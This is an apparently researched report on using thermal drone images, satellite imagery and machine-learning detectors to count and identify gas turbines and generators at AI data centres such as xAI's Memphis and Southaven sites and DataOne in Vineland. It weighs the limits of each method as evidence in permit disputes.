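| Site and date | Platform | Machines present | Machines hot | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, 24 April 2025 | aeroplane, handheld camera | 35 | 33 | mayor said 15 were running |
| Southaven, 31 October 2025 | aircraft | 18 | at least 9 | consultants described 17 as operating on 5 November |
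| Southaven, late January 2026 | rented drone | 27 | at least 15 | records showed 18 in use since November |
| Vineland, late June 2026 | drone | not reported | about 25 | none |
| Vineland, August 2026 | drone | 62 | at least 45 | regulator had issued no permits |

### Memphis

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit legal group, then photographed the site with help from SouthWings, which provides flights for conservation groups. The pictures showed 35 turbines. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates them to 9 April, but the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that SELC represents, dates them to March.

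An ordinary photograph could not show how many of the 35 turbines were running. According to SELC, Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said days later that only 15 were. SELC arranged a thermal flight for 24 April and found more than 30 turbines hot. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* gives the count as 33.

The mayor's figure could have been right that day only if 18 turbines had shut down shortly before the plane arrived. That is unlikely, but xAI could have started some of the 18 after he spoke. Oil & Gas Watch reported that the turbines were "running at full heat", which is more than a thermal image can show. DeSmog wrote more cautiously that the heat suggested they were operating.

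On 17 June SELC sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue. The NAACP's announcement cited the aerial photographs, the thermal images and newer satellite images. SELC says xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines, and in July the county approved a permit for 15. A local board later dismissed SELC's appeal as moot, so no court appears to have ruled on what the thermal images showed.

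### Southaven

The NAACP did sue over the second plant, which powers Colossus 2. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed in April, includes an ordinary photograph and a thermal image from a SouthWings flight on 31 October 2025. The photograph shows 18 turbines, and the lawyers identified at least nine as running. Five of the hot stacks were round, which identified their turbines as SMT-130s, a mobile version of the Titan 130. The other four were rectangular and belonged to TM2500s.

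The image's date matters to the case because the NAACP alleges that xAI was running turbines by October 2025, but the first email quoted in the complaint that describes them as operating is from 5 November. In that email, xAI's consultants told Mississippi's environmental regulator that all 17 SMT-130s and TM2500s were operating. The nine hot stacks don't contradict this, because the consultants probably meant that the turbines were in service, and some may have been idle when the plane passed.

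Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, flew a rented drone in late January 2026, using a model that search-and-rescue teams and utility inspectors also use. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that 15 of 27 turbines were running. Evan Simon, the reporter who flew the drone, showed the images to three specialists, including a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In Gillies's *Inside the reporting*, Simon gives the count as "at least 15".

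The records fit this count well. They showed that 18 turbines had been in use since November and that nine more were due by 18 December. The consultants had said that these nine would not run until they had pollution controls. The 12 turbines that Floodlight did not count as running were therefore probably the nine new ones and three others that were idle or hidden from the camera. xAI said in January that it was running 27 unpermitted turbines (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*), but 27 was the number on site.

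xAI did not respond to Floodlight, and the EPA referred questions about permits to local authorities. The Mississippi regulator accepted that turbines were operating but said they needed no permits because they were portable. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. It argued that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. That argument makes sense only if the turbines are running. The dispute is mainly about whether the law requires permits, so the thermal images have not faced much challenge.

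The complaint's evidence that turbines were running comes from the October flight. It uses satellite photographs only to show that at least 27 turbines were still present on three dates between February and April 2026. Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, shows Floodlight's footage on its page about the case. The judge has since refused to dismiss the suit (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Courts normally assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true when deciding whether to dismiss a suit, so this ruling did not test the images.

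### Vineland

Floodlight used the same method in August 2026 at DataOne, a partly built data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, that is due to supply Microsoft with AI computing. *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* (Simon, 2026) reported that at least 45 of the site's 62 trailer-sized gas generators were running. A thermal drone flight by SynMax had appeared to show 25 running in late June.

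The increase suggests that DataOne was using more of its generators, though the two teams may have counted differently. Neither flight could show when the generators first ran. Maintenance logs suggest that the first ones started in October 2025.

DataOne did not answer questions about the generators but said it was committed to meeting all permitting requirements. State inspectors had already noticed the machines on 29 July, before Floodlight's flight. On 22 September, less than a month after the story appeared, New Jersey issued its largest fine yet against a data centre and let the generators run for another 45 days (Simon 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*). The fine was $1.07 million (Simon 2026, *How a drone investigation uncovered pollution violations*).

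### What a hot stack proves

Sunlight can warm a steel stack by tens of degrees, but only exhaust is likely to heat it by hundreds. A very hot stack therefore proves that its turbine burned fuel recently. How recently depends on how fast the metal cools:

excess temperature = starting excess × exp(−time ÷ time constant)

The excess is the difference in temperature between the metal and the surrounding air. The time constant is the wall's heat capacity divided by its rate of heat loss per degree of excess. A bare steel wall 6 mm thick stores about 23,000 joules per square metre for each degree. If it loses 25 watts per square metre for each degree of excess, the time constant is about 920 seconds, or 15 minutes. An initial excess of 475 °C would fall to about 70 °C after half an hour and 10 °C after an hour.

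These figures are illustrative, and real stacks could cool much more slowly. If insulation cut the heat loss to a tenth, the wall would take about ten hours to cool to the same 10 °C excess. Pollution-control equipment also adds heavy material that stays warm. In an image without a temperature scale, a turbine that stopped an hour ago could look much like one that is still running.

A second image an hour or two later would help identify the running turbines, because their stacks stay hot while the others cool. A camera that can record hot carbon dioxide would do this faster, since the exhaust plume disappears within seconds of shutdown. Sound can also confirm that a plant is running. Simon says this was fairly obvious to anyone within earshot at Southaven, but he could not tell from the noise how many turbines were on.

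A hot stack is poor evidence of load, because a gas turbine spinning at full speed without supplying any electricity can still burn roughly a quarter of its full-power fuel, and its exhaust heats the stack. Some turbines also restrict their air intake at part load, which keeps the exhaust hot. By the complaint's capacity figures, the nine turbines identified in October could together generate at most 153 to 165 MW, but the image does not show how much they were generating.

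Heat is an even worse guide to pollution. Some of the Southaven turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which passes the exhaust over a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides. The NAACP says pollution controls could cut these emissions by about 90% on the turbines without them. Two equally hot stacks could therefore differ tenfold in their nitrogen oxide emissions. The complaint's total of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is an estimate of what all 27 turbines could emit, not a measurement from the images.

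### Hours of operation and repeat flights

One flight is also weak evidence of how many hours a turbine runs. If 15 of 27 turbines are hot at one moment, those 15 might run constantly while the rest never start, or all 27 might take turns, each running about 56% of the time. The emails make turn-taking unlikely at Southaven, but the image alone could not rule it out.

The NAACP is asking the court for penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation, but one thermal image is direct evidence for only one day. Emails, operating logs or fuel records have to provide the evidence for the other days.

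Repeat flights narrow the estimate of how often a turbine runs. If a crew visits at random times and finds the same turbine running every time, then after one flight the crew can be 95% confident only that it runs at least 5% of the time. After five flights the figure is 55%, and after ten it is 74%. Each percentage is the smallest share of time the turbine could run and still have a one-in-twenty chance of giving hot readings on every flight.

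Crews prefer to fly in daylight and good weather, so their flights are not a random sample of a plant's operating hours. A winter storm grounded Floodlight's rented drone for nearly a week. Daytime flights could make a plant that runs only at night look idle, or one that runs only during the day look as if it never stops.

The turbines on site can also change between flights. Southaven had 27 turbines when Floodlight flew in January 2026. By May it had 33, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, and by July regulators counted 69. A count of running turbines from January is therefore almost useless for estimating how many were running in July. To follow individual turbines, an analyst would have to match each one by position and shape across the flights. No one appears to have published such a comparison for Southaven.

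### How Epoch AI uses thermal images

Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to help determine when data centres are operational and to identify cooling and power equipment, according to its *Methodology*.

Thermal imagery can show whether cooling units are in use. Epoch AI's main method cannot, because it relies on the units visible in optical images. But Epoch AI does not report how often its thermal judgements are right. Load-bank tests also warm the coolers, so it is harder to confirm that computing has started than that a turbine has started.

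### From a drone to a satellite

Drones usually photograph power plants from the side. At 300 m from a stack, each pixel of a typical thermal drone camera would cover about 27 cm. A 3 m stack opening would be about 11 pixels across, and a stack as tall as a three-storey building would be more than 30 pixels high. That is enough detail to trace the heat from a stack to a particular machine.

In a side view, the front row of stacks can hide those behind it, which is one reason to treat such a count as a minimum. The camera also records mainly the outside of each stack, where insulation or bare metal can make a running turbine look cool. A satellite looking straight down can record the hotter metal inside the opening, unless a silencer or rain cap blocks the view.

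Aircraft and drones can fly below high cloud and wait for a good moment, but they need legal access to the airspace. Simon first tried a park in Southaven, where the height limit kept his drone too low to clear the trees. He eventually took off from the back garden of a resident who lives across the street from the plant. A satellite needs no launch site nearby and can image places where outsiders can't fly drones.

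A satellite with 3.5 m pixels, such as HotSat-2, could probably reproduce the basic comparison between the number of turbines present, counted in an optical image, and the number that are hot. At Southaven it should be able to show that many stacks were hot and others cold, if the stacks were far enough apart. It could not distinguish the round stacks from the rectangular ones, so an analyst would have to match each hot spot to a machine in the optical image.

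Satellite images would have the same problem with turbines that have just stopped. In the earlier example, where a stack opening fills 58% of a 3.5 m pixel, metal that had cooled to 100 °C would still give a mid-wave reading of about 80 °C. Load, running hours and emissions would be no easier to judge from orbit.

HotSat-2 launched two months after Floodlight's Southaven flight, so it has no image to compare with any of the three xAI thermal counts. A new drone flight at Southaven, timed to match a satellite pass, would show how many running turbines the satellite misses, and xAI's operating logs for the same hour would show how many the drone misses.

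## How are turbines, engines and backup generators told apart in optical images?

Before analysts can count running turbines, they have to identify which machines are turbines. Floodlight could report that 15 of 27 turbines were running at Southaven only because someone had already distinguished those 27 from the other equipment there. Analysts usually do this with optical images, which record reflected sunlight, as ordinary photographs do.

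The most detailed public guide is the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, worked mainly from pictures of known US sites and recommends a resolution of 50 cm or better. Because equipment varies so much between sites, the descriptions are meant as guidelines, not rules.

### What each machine looks like

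Most turbines are long and narrow from above. Solar Turbines lists a 15 MW version of its Titan 130 at 14.0 by 3.2 m, while Siemens' *Gas turbine SGT-800* gives 20.8 by 7.3 m for a larger industrial machine. GE Vernova's *Proven flexibility, technology and performance* lists the LM2500XPRESS, an aeroderivative turbine that arrives in ten factory-built modules, at 28.5 by 3 m. The trailer-mounted TM2500 is nearly the same size, but a data sheet from the rental company APR Energy, *TM2500 GEN8 Mobile Gas Turbine* (2025), gives its footprint as 24 by 6.5 m.

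The table combines such dimensions with descriptions from the guide and Epoch AI. The sizes of megawatt-scale engines and diesels are typical values, and the resolutions for engines are estimates based on the width of their exhaust pipes.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Approximate size | Resolution needed | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed turbine | long enclosure, wide stack, large air-filter house | 14 × 3 m to 29 × 3 m, some 7 m wide | 50 cm | trailer-mounted turbine |
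| Trailer-mounted turbine | the same parts on or beside trailers | 28 × 3 m alone, 24 × 6.5 m installed | 50 cm, or 30 cm for the stack's shape | stored trailers, fixed turbine |
| Gas engine | box with a thin exhaust pipe and radiator fans, or a long hall with many pipes | 4–7 × 2 m below 1 MW, about 12 × 3 m above | 30 cm | backup diesel, chiller |
| Backup diesel | pale boxes in a row beside the data hall | similar to a gas engine | 50 cm for the row, 30 cm for exhausts | gas engine, battery container |
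| Air-cooled chiller | box with a grid of small fans | about 12 × 2.4 m | 50 cm for the unit, 30 cm or finer for the fans | dry cooler, engine radiator |
| Cooling tower | broad block with a few large fans | fans up to about 5.5 m wide | 50 cm | air-cooled condenser |
| Substation | grey pad with transformers and steel frames | tens of metres or more on each side | 50 cm | the power plant's own switchyard |

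### Counting the pixels in a stack

The 3 m stack from the earlier examples shows why resolution matters so much:

| Resolution | Pixels across the stack | Pixels needed to cover its opening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.8 |
| 50 cm | 6 | 28 |
| 30 cm | 10 | 79 |

A round stack 3 m wide can't be distinguished from its surroundings in Sentinel-2's free optical images, which have a resolution of 10 m, though they can still show when a developer clears land or puts on a roof. At 3 m resolution, the stack is at best a single odd pixel. At 50 cm, its outline is visible and it covers about 28 pixels. A square stack of the same width would cover 36, but slight blurring could hide the difference at the corners.

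Stack shape can help identify a turbine's model, as it did for the NAACP's lawyers at Southaven. The Federation of American Scientists describes turbine stacks as cylinders that look circular from above, but the TM2500's stacks are rectangular, so an analyst who searched only for circles would miss them.

### Recognising a turbine

A wide stack next to a large filter house is the best sign of a turbine, because turbines move far more air than engines do. APR Energy lists an exhaust flow of about 91 kg per second for the TM2500. Nearly all of that mass enters as air, at roughly 75 m³ per second. If the air passes through the filters at 3 m per second, the filter face must be about 25 m². A 4 MW piston engine produces perhaps 6 or 7 kg of exhaust per second, and its pipe is typically less than a metre wide.

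The layout of these parts varies. On one version of the TM2500, the filter and exhaust duct both sit on top of the main trailer, according to GE Aerospace's *GE's Trailer-Mounted TM2500 Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Joins ecomagination*. Solar sells the Titan 130 with an exhaust that leaves either through the end of the machine or at right angles to it, so two Titan 130s can have their stacks in different places.

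Analysts should count turbines by their exhaust stacks rather than by their trailers. APR Energy's version of the TM2500 uses three trailers, so counting each trailer as a turbine would triple the total.

A turbine's footprint is also a poor guide to its output. Solar Turbines advertises its *Titan 250* as producing 50% more power than the Titan 130 in the same footprint. GE Vernova's LM6000 generates 51 to 57 MW from a package 20.4 m long, whereas the longer LM2500XPRESS generates about 35 MW.

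The LM6000 is much taller, however, and an analyst can measure height from a shadow on level ground:

height = shadow length × tan(sun's elevation)

In Memphis on 19 October, the noon sun is about 45° above the horizon, so a shadow is as long as the object is tall. A 14.4 m tall LM6000 would cast a shadow 29 pixels long in an image with 50 cm pixels, compared with 16 pixels for the 8.2 m tall LM2500XPRESS.

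A power plant usually has several identical machines in evenly spaced rows, all facing the same way. It also needs a gas supply, but many gas pipes run underground, and a pipe 30 cm wide is only one pixel across even in an image with 30 cm pixels. The strip of land that crews clear to lay the pipe is easier to find. It is commonly 15 to 30 m wide, and even Sentinel-2 can record it while the soil is bare.

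### Cooling equipment and substations

Fans distinguish most cooling equipment from generators. In a close-up of Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit and concluded that the units were air-cooled chillers. A fan about a metre wide is only about two pixels wide in an image at 50 cm resolution, so the group prefers resolutions of 30 cm or finer for this work.

Cooling towers have fewer, larger fans. The fans at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 m wide, or 11 pixels across at 50 cm resolution. A single fan could be mistaken for a turbine stack, but cooling-tower fans sit in rows on a broad block with no filter house.

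Large fans can belong to air-cooled condensers as well as cooling towers. Epoch AI mistook condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and its model then gave an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW for one building. Cooling equipment is also hard to find at standard Amazon data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

Substations are usually easy to recognise in the US, but in China and the United Arab Emirates they are often inside buildings. Cables coming out of the building may be the only clue.

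### Engines that look like backup generators

Gas engines that run all day can look almost the same as diesels that run only in emergencies. Caterpillar's *DG350 GC (3 phase)* describes a 350 kW gas generator, certified for non-emergency use, that measures 3.9 by 1.8 m. A standby diesel of the same power measures 4.6 by 1.6 m, according to Caterpillar's *D350 GC C13 (60 Hz)*. The lengths differ by less than two pixels at 50 cm resolution, and a weatherproof enclosure would hide the difference.

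Caterpillar's *C13, C15, C18 WP Enclosure. 350-600 kW 60 Hz* lists enclosures 4.9 to 7.3 m long and about 2 m wide, with the exhaust silencers inside. The 450 kW engines planned for Meta's El Paso site are in that power range. If they come in similar enclosures, an analyst could mistake the plant for an unusually large set of backup generators.

Backup diesels normally stand in rows along the walls of the data halls, while engines that supply the whole site are more likely to have a yard of their own. Fuel equipment is another clue. Diesels need tanks, although these are often underneath the generators and hidden from above, and gas engines need a pipeline and a pressure-regulating station.

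Visible fans are a less reliable clue. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes backup generators from cooling equipment by the generators' lack of visible fans, but many containerised gas engines have radiators with fans on the roof, so they can resemble chillers.

Air-quality permits can settle the question because they typically give the number of backup generators and the capacity of each.

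### Buildings and containers

Medium-speed engines of 5 to 20 MW usually stand indoors. From above, the plant looks like a long building with a row of exhaust pipes and a large bank of radiators outside. Counting the pipes gives a minimum number of engines, because builders sometimes bundle several pipes into one stack.

Older images may show what is under the roof. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using pictures of a data hall's foundations to estimate how many rows of racks it will hold. The same method should work for an engine hall, because each engine needs its own heavy foundation.

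Containers are harder to identify, since one could hold an engine, batteries, switchgear or an office. A visible exhaust pipe suggests an engine, but not seeing one is only weak evidence against an engine at 50 cm resolution, where a pipe 80 cm wide is less than two pixels across. Batteries often stand in regular blocks with transformers between them.

The Federation of American Scientists judged that white objects in an unpaved lot south of the Colossus 1 car park were mobile containers, probably for storage or construction. It based this on the open lot and the movable objects nearby. That evidence makes the judgment reasonable but can't confirm what is inside the containers.

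### Colossus

In August 2024, SELC and several community groups wrote to the county health department that xAI had installed at least 18 turbines at Colossus 1 (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*). The count came from satellite images. The model of the four largest, the 16 MW SMT-130, was visible from the edge of xAI's property, and the letter cites a newspaper photograph taken from the ground.

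No one had confirmed the model of the other 14. A news report described them as 2.5 MW turbines from VoltaGrid, but Pearson and colleagues traced this claim to a social media user's reading of satellite images. VoltaGrid is known mainly for generators with piston engines, so the units may have been engines.

Later counts rose and then fell. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) lists the 35 turbines in the spring 2025 aerial photographs at a total of 422 MW, an average of 12 MW each. One of those photographs is dated 31 March, which supports the NAACP's dating of the flight. In June, new satellite images showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and added three larger ones, according to the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025). In July, when the county issued a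 permit for 15 turbines, 24 were on site (*xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*).

The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October 2025. Its author identified the turbines by these features:

- round exhaust stacks
- square grey air-filter houses just north of the stacks
- pale shapes like mushroom caps north of the filters, with curved shadows
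- neat rows of machines that all face the same way

The backup generators were smaller, pale and shaped like containers, with no strong distinguishing features, so their size and arrangement were the main clues for identifying them. The site's cooling equipment was easier to classify because its cooling towers have a few large fans, while its air-cooled chillers have many small ones.

Documents supported the identification of the substations. In July 2024, the local utility had marked two of them on a Google Earth image, with capacities of 8 and 150 MW. The analysis assigned about 150 MW to a third because it was roughly the same size as the second. This estimate was not a blind test, because the utility had announced another 150 MW for the site in May 2025, months before the analyzed image was taken.

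The Federation of American Scientists concludes from the count of 12 turbines that xAI was complying with its permit. That number was within the limit of 15, but the permit covers a particular model, the SMT-130, according to *Primary documents*, an online collection of records about xAI. A count alone cannot show that the 12 turbines were of that model or met their emission limits. The count also covers only one site, and twelve days later the NAACP's flight photographed 18 turbines across the state line at Southaven.

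The analysis also gets the permit's history wrong. It dates an offer of permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024, but the health department said in August 2024 that it had no applications for the address, and xAI applied in January 2025. The error matters because an analyst has to compare each image with the permit in force when the image was taken.

The outlines on the image came from Epoch AI's online satellite viewer, and the analyst had helped draw outlines for that viewer, so the two organisations' readings of Colossus are not independent.

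### Stargate Abilene

The same viewer supplied a marked-up image of Stargate Abilene from 26 September 2025, with the gas plant outlined in pink. In another marked-up image, Epoch AI outlines chillers around the data halls, substations at the lower left and the turbines together at the lower right. The turbines stand apart from the halls, which makes them easier to distinguish from backup generators.

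Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* used images to estimate that work on the plant's turbines began in December 2024 and finished in January 2026. If those dates are right, the September image shows an unfinished plant.

The turbine models came from a permit application, which *The Machine That Builds the Machine* reports lists five 38 MW Titan 350s and five 34.1 MW LM2500s, a total of 360.5 MW. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* gives the same total, as does Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*, which reported it from public filings before the plant existed. The sources agree because they all rely on filings, so they do not independently confirm the total.

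SynMax confirmed from its own imagery that the plant had ten generator units. It called them GE Vernova turbines, although the permit names two makers. This may be loose wording rather than a misreading. Treating all ten as 34.1 MW machines would understate the plant's capacity by only about 5%.

The two models may be hard to tell apart by measuring them. GE Vernova says that the LM2500XPRESS turbines ordered by Crusoe, the site's developer, will have catalytic exhaust treatment. This equipment normally adds a large duct between the turbine and its stack. The duct makes the outline longer than the listed 28.5 m and could be mistaken for a heat-recovery boiler. A ground photograph would help. The stacks are visible from a house about 460 m away, according to KEYT's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*.

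The pink outline marks "main" power, but that role cannot be determined from an image. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the site was using both gas and grid power in April 2026. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is working, and they would look the same after that change.

### Machines that are not connected

A turbine can stand at a site for weeks before it generates anything. Pearson and colleagues counted 18 turbines at Colossus in August 2024 and noted three more that did not appear to be operating yet. Counting all 21 would have overstated the number in use by a sixth.

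Missing parts are the clearest sign that a turbine is not ready. Siemens' *SGT-A45 SGT-750 gas turbines* (2018) shows a mobile turbine that travels on three trailers, with its air filter and exhaust stack shipped separately. If the trailers are on site but the stack is not, the turbine cannot be running.

Spacing can also help distinguish stored turbines from installed ones. TM2500 trailers parked a metre apart would be about 4 m from centre to centre, or 8 pixels at 50 cm resolution. Installed units with APR Energy's 6.5 m footprint would be at least 13 pixels from centre to centre if they stood side by side. A tight row therefore suggests storage, although it could also be several trailers that make up a single turbine.

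Cables, pipes and finished ground around a machine suggest it is connected. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI thought the turbines looked connected partly because there was little construction around them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But a turbine on finished ground may still be waiting for gas or a permit, and only a thermal image or operating records can show whether it has run.

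These clues are weakest for small turbines that are delivered fully assembled. The 5 MW SMT60 carries its air filters and exhaust on a single trailer, so it looks much the same whether it is parked or installed. It has only three main connections and needs no crane. Solar Turbines' *Solar Mobile Turbomachinery* lists a set-up time of less than six hours, so a unit that was disconnected in a morning image could be generating power by the evening.

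## How well can machine learning find and count generating units?

An analyst can count the turbines at one site by eye, but counting them at hundreds of sites every month would be slow. Object detection, a machine learning method that draws a labeled box around each object of a chosen kind, could speed this up. Health officials already use it to find cooling towers on city roofs. No one appears to have published a detector for gas turbines or rows of generators, so the tests on cooling equipment are the best guide to how well one would work.

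### From an image to a count

Detectors work on small images, so the software first cuts the satellite image into tiles. At 30 cm resolution, a site 2 km across is about 6,700 pixels wide, while a tile is often 640 pixels, or 192 m. Neighbouring tiles must overlap by more than the length of the longest machine, so that a machine on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations* (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used tiles 1,280 pixels wide with a 5% overlap, or 64 pixels. At 30 cm resolution, that overlap would be 19 m, which is enough for most rooftop cooling towers but too short for a 28 m turbine trailer.

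People then draw a box around every machine in a set of training images. Upright boxes, with sides parallel to the edges of the image, suit cooling towers because many are roughly square, but they fit long, narrow turbine trailers poorly when the trailers lie at an angle. A trailer 28 m long and 3 m wide that lies at 45° needs an upright box 22 m on each side and fills 17% of it. A rotated box also records an angle, so it can fit the trailer closely.

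Developers usually start with a detector that already recognises everyday objects. Wong and colleagues took one trained on more than 200,000 ordinary photographs and trained it further on cooling towers. During training, the software compares the boxes it draws with those drawn by people and adjusts itself to reduce the differences. Developers keep some images back for testing. For power plants, they should keep back whole sites, because two pictures of the same yard are nearly identical.

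The trained detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and it often draws several boxes around one machine. The software discards boxes with low scores. To remove duplicates, it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. It then converts the boxes to map coordinates, removes duplicates again where tiles overlap, and counts the rest.

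### Good boxes and bad counts

Researchers test a detector by comparing its boxes with human labels. The usual measure is the overlap score, also known as intersection over union:

overlap score = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

A predicted box scores 1 if it matches the true box exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. Many tests, including the one in Chen's Stanford student project, *Rooftop HVAC equipment detection from aerial imagery*, count a detection as correct if it scores above 0.5. That threshold is hard to meet for a narrow machine, because a box of the right size scores only 0.5 if it is off to one side by a third of the machine's width. For a turbine 3 m wide, that is 1 m, or two pixels at 50 cm resolution.

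Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects detected. Accepting only boxes with high confidence usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision measures the whole trade-off as the area under a graph of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. But a count comes from just one confidence setting, so a high average precision does not guarantee a good count. The count has its own measure:

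count error = (machines counted − machines present) ÷ machines present

The number of units a detector counts equals the number present multiplied by its recall and divided by its precision. A detector with 80% precision and 80% recall gets the total right because its misses and false alarms cancel out.

Software that removes duplicate detections can badly undercount turbines parked in tight rows. Suppose ten of the 28 m trailers stand a metre apart, at 45° to the edges of the image, and the detector draws an upright box that fits each one exactly. Neighbouring boxes have an overlap score of 0.61. If the software treats boxes that score above 0.5 as duplicates, it deletes real turbines and reports only four or five. Rotated boxes around the same trailers would not overlap, so all ten would be counted.

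An overall score can hide undercounting in tight rows. A test might contain 900 well-spaced turbines and ten tight rows of ten. A detector that found every well-spaced turbine and half of each row, with no false alarms, would have 95% recall and an average precision of about 0.95. But it would report only five turbines at any site with a tight row of ten.

The detector may also draw one long box around a whole row, and some scoring rules do not penalise this. *Object sieving and morphological closing to reduce false detections* (2020) counts a real object as missed only if no detection touches it. Under that rule, a single box across ten generators would have perfect precision and recall, even though it counts them as one. The 0.5 rule is better for counting because a box around two machines of equal size cannot score above 0.5 against either one.

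### Cooling towers

Wong and colleagues, who include researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, built TowerScout to detect cooling towers in images. Cooling towers can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, so officials have to find those near an outbreak quickly. The team trained TowerScout on 2,051 images containing 7,292 towers. The detector accepts a possible tower if its confidence is at least 0.65 and rejects it if its confidence is below 0.25. A separate image classifier decides the cases in between.

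In New York and Philadelphia, where most of the training images came from, TowerScout found 1,582 of 1,663 towers and raised 174 false alarms. It therefore counted 1,756 towers, 5.6% too many. In Boston, which was not in the training data, it found 578 of 631 and raised 137 false alarms, for a count 13% too high.

In Athens, Georgia, also new to the detector, it found 53 of 61 towers and raised nine false alarms. The total of 62 was only one too high because the false alarms offset the missed towers, but the detector missed a larger share of towers there than in any of the other cities.

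In these scores, a detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real tower at all, because health officials need the address and not the exact position. Wong and colleagues caution that counting individual towers may need different measures.

People also disagree about the count. Four epidemiologists searched the same 45 blocks of Manhattan and found 269, 297, 302 and 375 towers, while TowerScout found 351. The study did not establish the true number, so it is unclear which count was most accurate. In the main test, some detections scored as false alarms were real towers that the human labellers had missed.

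*Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (Barth, Menberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on a much larger set of 112,800 images, with more than 300,000 labelled units from ten German and US cities. The images have resolutions of 7 to 30 cm, and the labelled units include air-cooled condensers, rooftop units and cooling towers. The detector's average precision ranged from 0.80 for cooling towers with hidden fans to 0.87 for those with a large fan on top.

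The image total overstates the variety, because the team cut overlapping tiles and made six rotated pictures of each unit. If pictures of the same unit ended up in both the training and test sets, the scores would be too high.

This study also tested counting with another detector that was trained on about 98,000 fans. Its total fan count was within 1% of the true number for air-cooled condensers and 3.8% too high for rooftop units. Errors on individual units were larger. For condensers, the typical error was 53 kW of estimated cooling capacity, or about one fan by the team's conversion. Missing one fan matters much more on a unit with two fans than on a chiller with 24. Generator counts can likewise be accurate in total across many sites but poor at single sites.

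### Rooftop units, wells and power-plant parts

Chen's detector shows that a small training set can produce high recall but an inaccurate count. The project used 98 images at 7.5 cm resolution, containing 635 rooftop cooling units, and reserved only ten of them for testing. Recall was 92% but precision was 58%, so the detector would report about 160 units for every 100 present. In one image it drew several boxes on a single large unit. A detector could make the same mistake on an engine container with a radiator at one end and an exhaust at the other.

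Esri, a mapping software company, offers a ready-made cooling-tower detector for US images with a resolution of 4 to 15 cm. ArcGIS's *Introduction to the model* lists an average precision of 0.72 but not the number of training images.

The nearest example for power-plant parts is Yao and colleagues' detector for chimneys and condensing towers. Chen mentions it but doesn't give its accuracy.

Results are clearer for oil and gas equipment. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports 94% recall and 90% precision for fracking wells in images from WorldView-3, a satellite with a resolution of about 30 cm. Recall was still 88% with Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels. The cleared ground around a fracking well is often about 100 m wide, so the detector was probably recognising whole sites, which is much easier than distinguishing the individual machines on them.

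The table converts each pair of precision and recall figures into the count that the detector would report for 100 real objects.

| Detector and test | Training or total data | Resolution | Precision | Recall | Count per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, New York and Philadelphia | 2,051 images, 7,292 towers | varies | 90% | 95% | 106 |
| Wong and colleagues, Boston | same | varies | 81% | 92% | 113 |
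| Wong and colleagues, Athens | same | varies | 85% | 87% | 102 |
| Chen, rooftop units | 98 images, 635 units | 7.5 cm | 58% | 92% | 158 |
| *GATR*, fracking wells | – | about 30 cm | 90% | 94% | 104 |

The results for cooling equipment come mostly from aerial photographs, which are sharper than satellite images. A metre-wide gap between two chillers spans 13 pixels at 7.5 cm per pixel, three at 30 cm and two at 50 cm. A detector could therefore easily separate the chillers in an aerial photograph but merge them in a satellite image.

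### Detectors for generators

*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used machine learning to map wind turbines and solar farms worldwide. It trained its models on labels from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, and used another model to filter out false alarms. It also dated the construction of these sites, going back to October 2017. A similar record for gas generators would show when each plant grew, but creating it would require a large set of labelled generators.

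There seems to be no public dataset for finding generating units with machine learning, and no public benchmark for counting generators in rows. Companies may have private ones. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) doesn't say whether people or software counted the generators in its June drone images of Vineland. Epoch AI describes a largely manual process for finding data centres in images.

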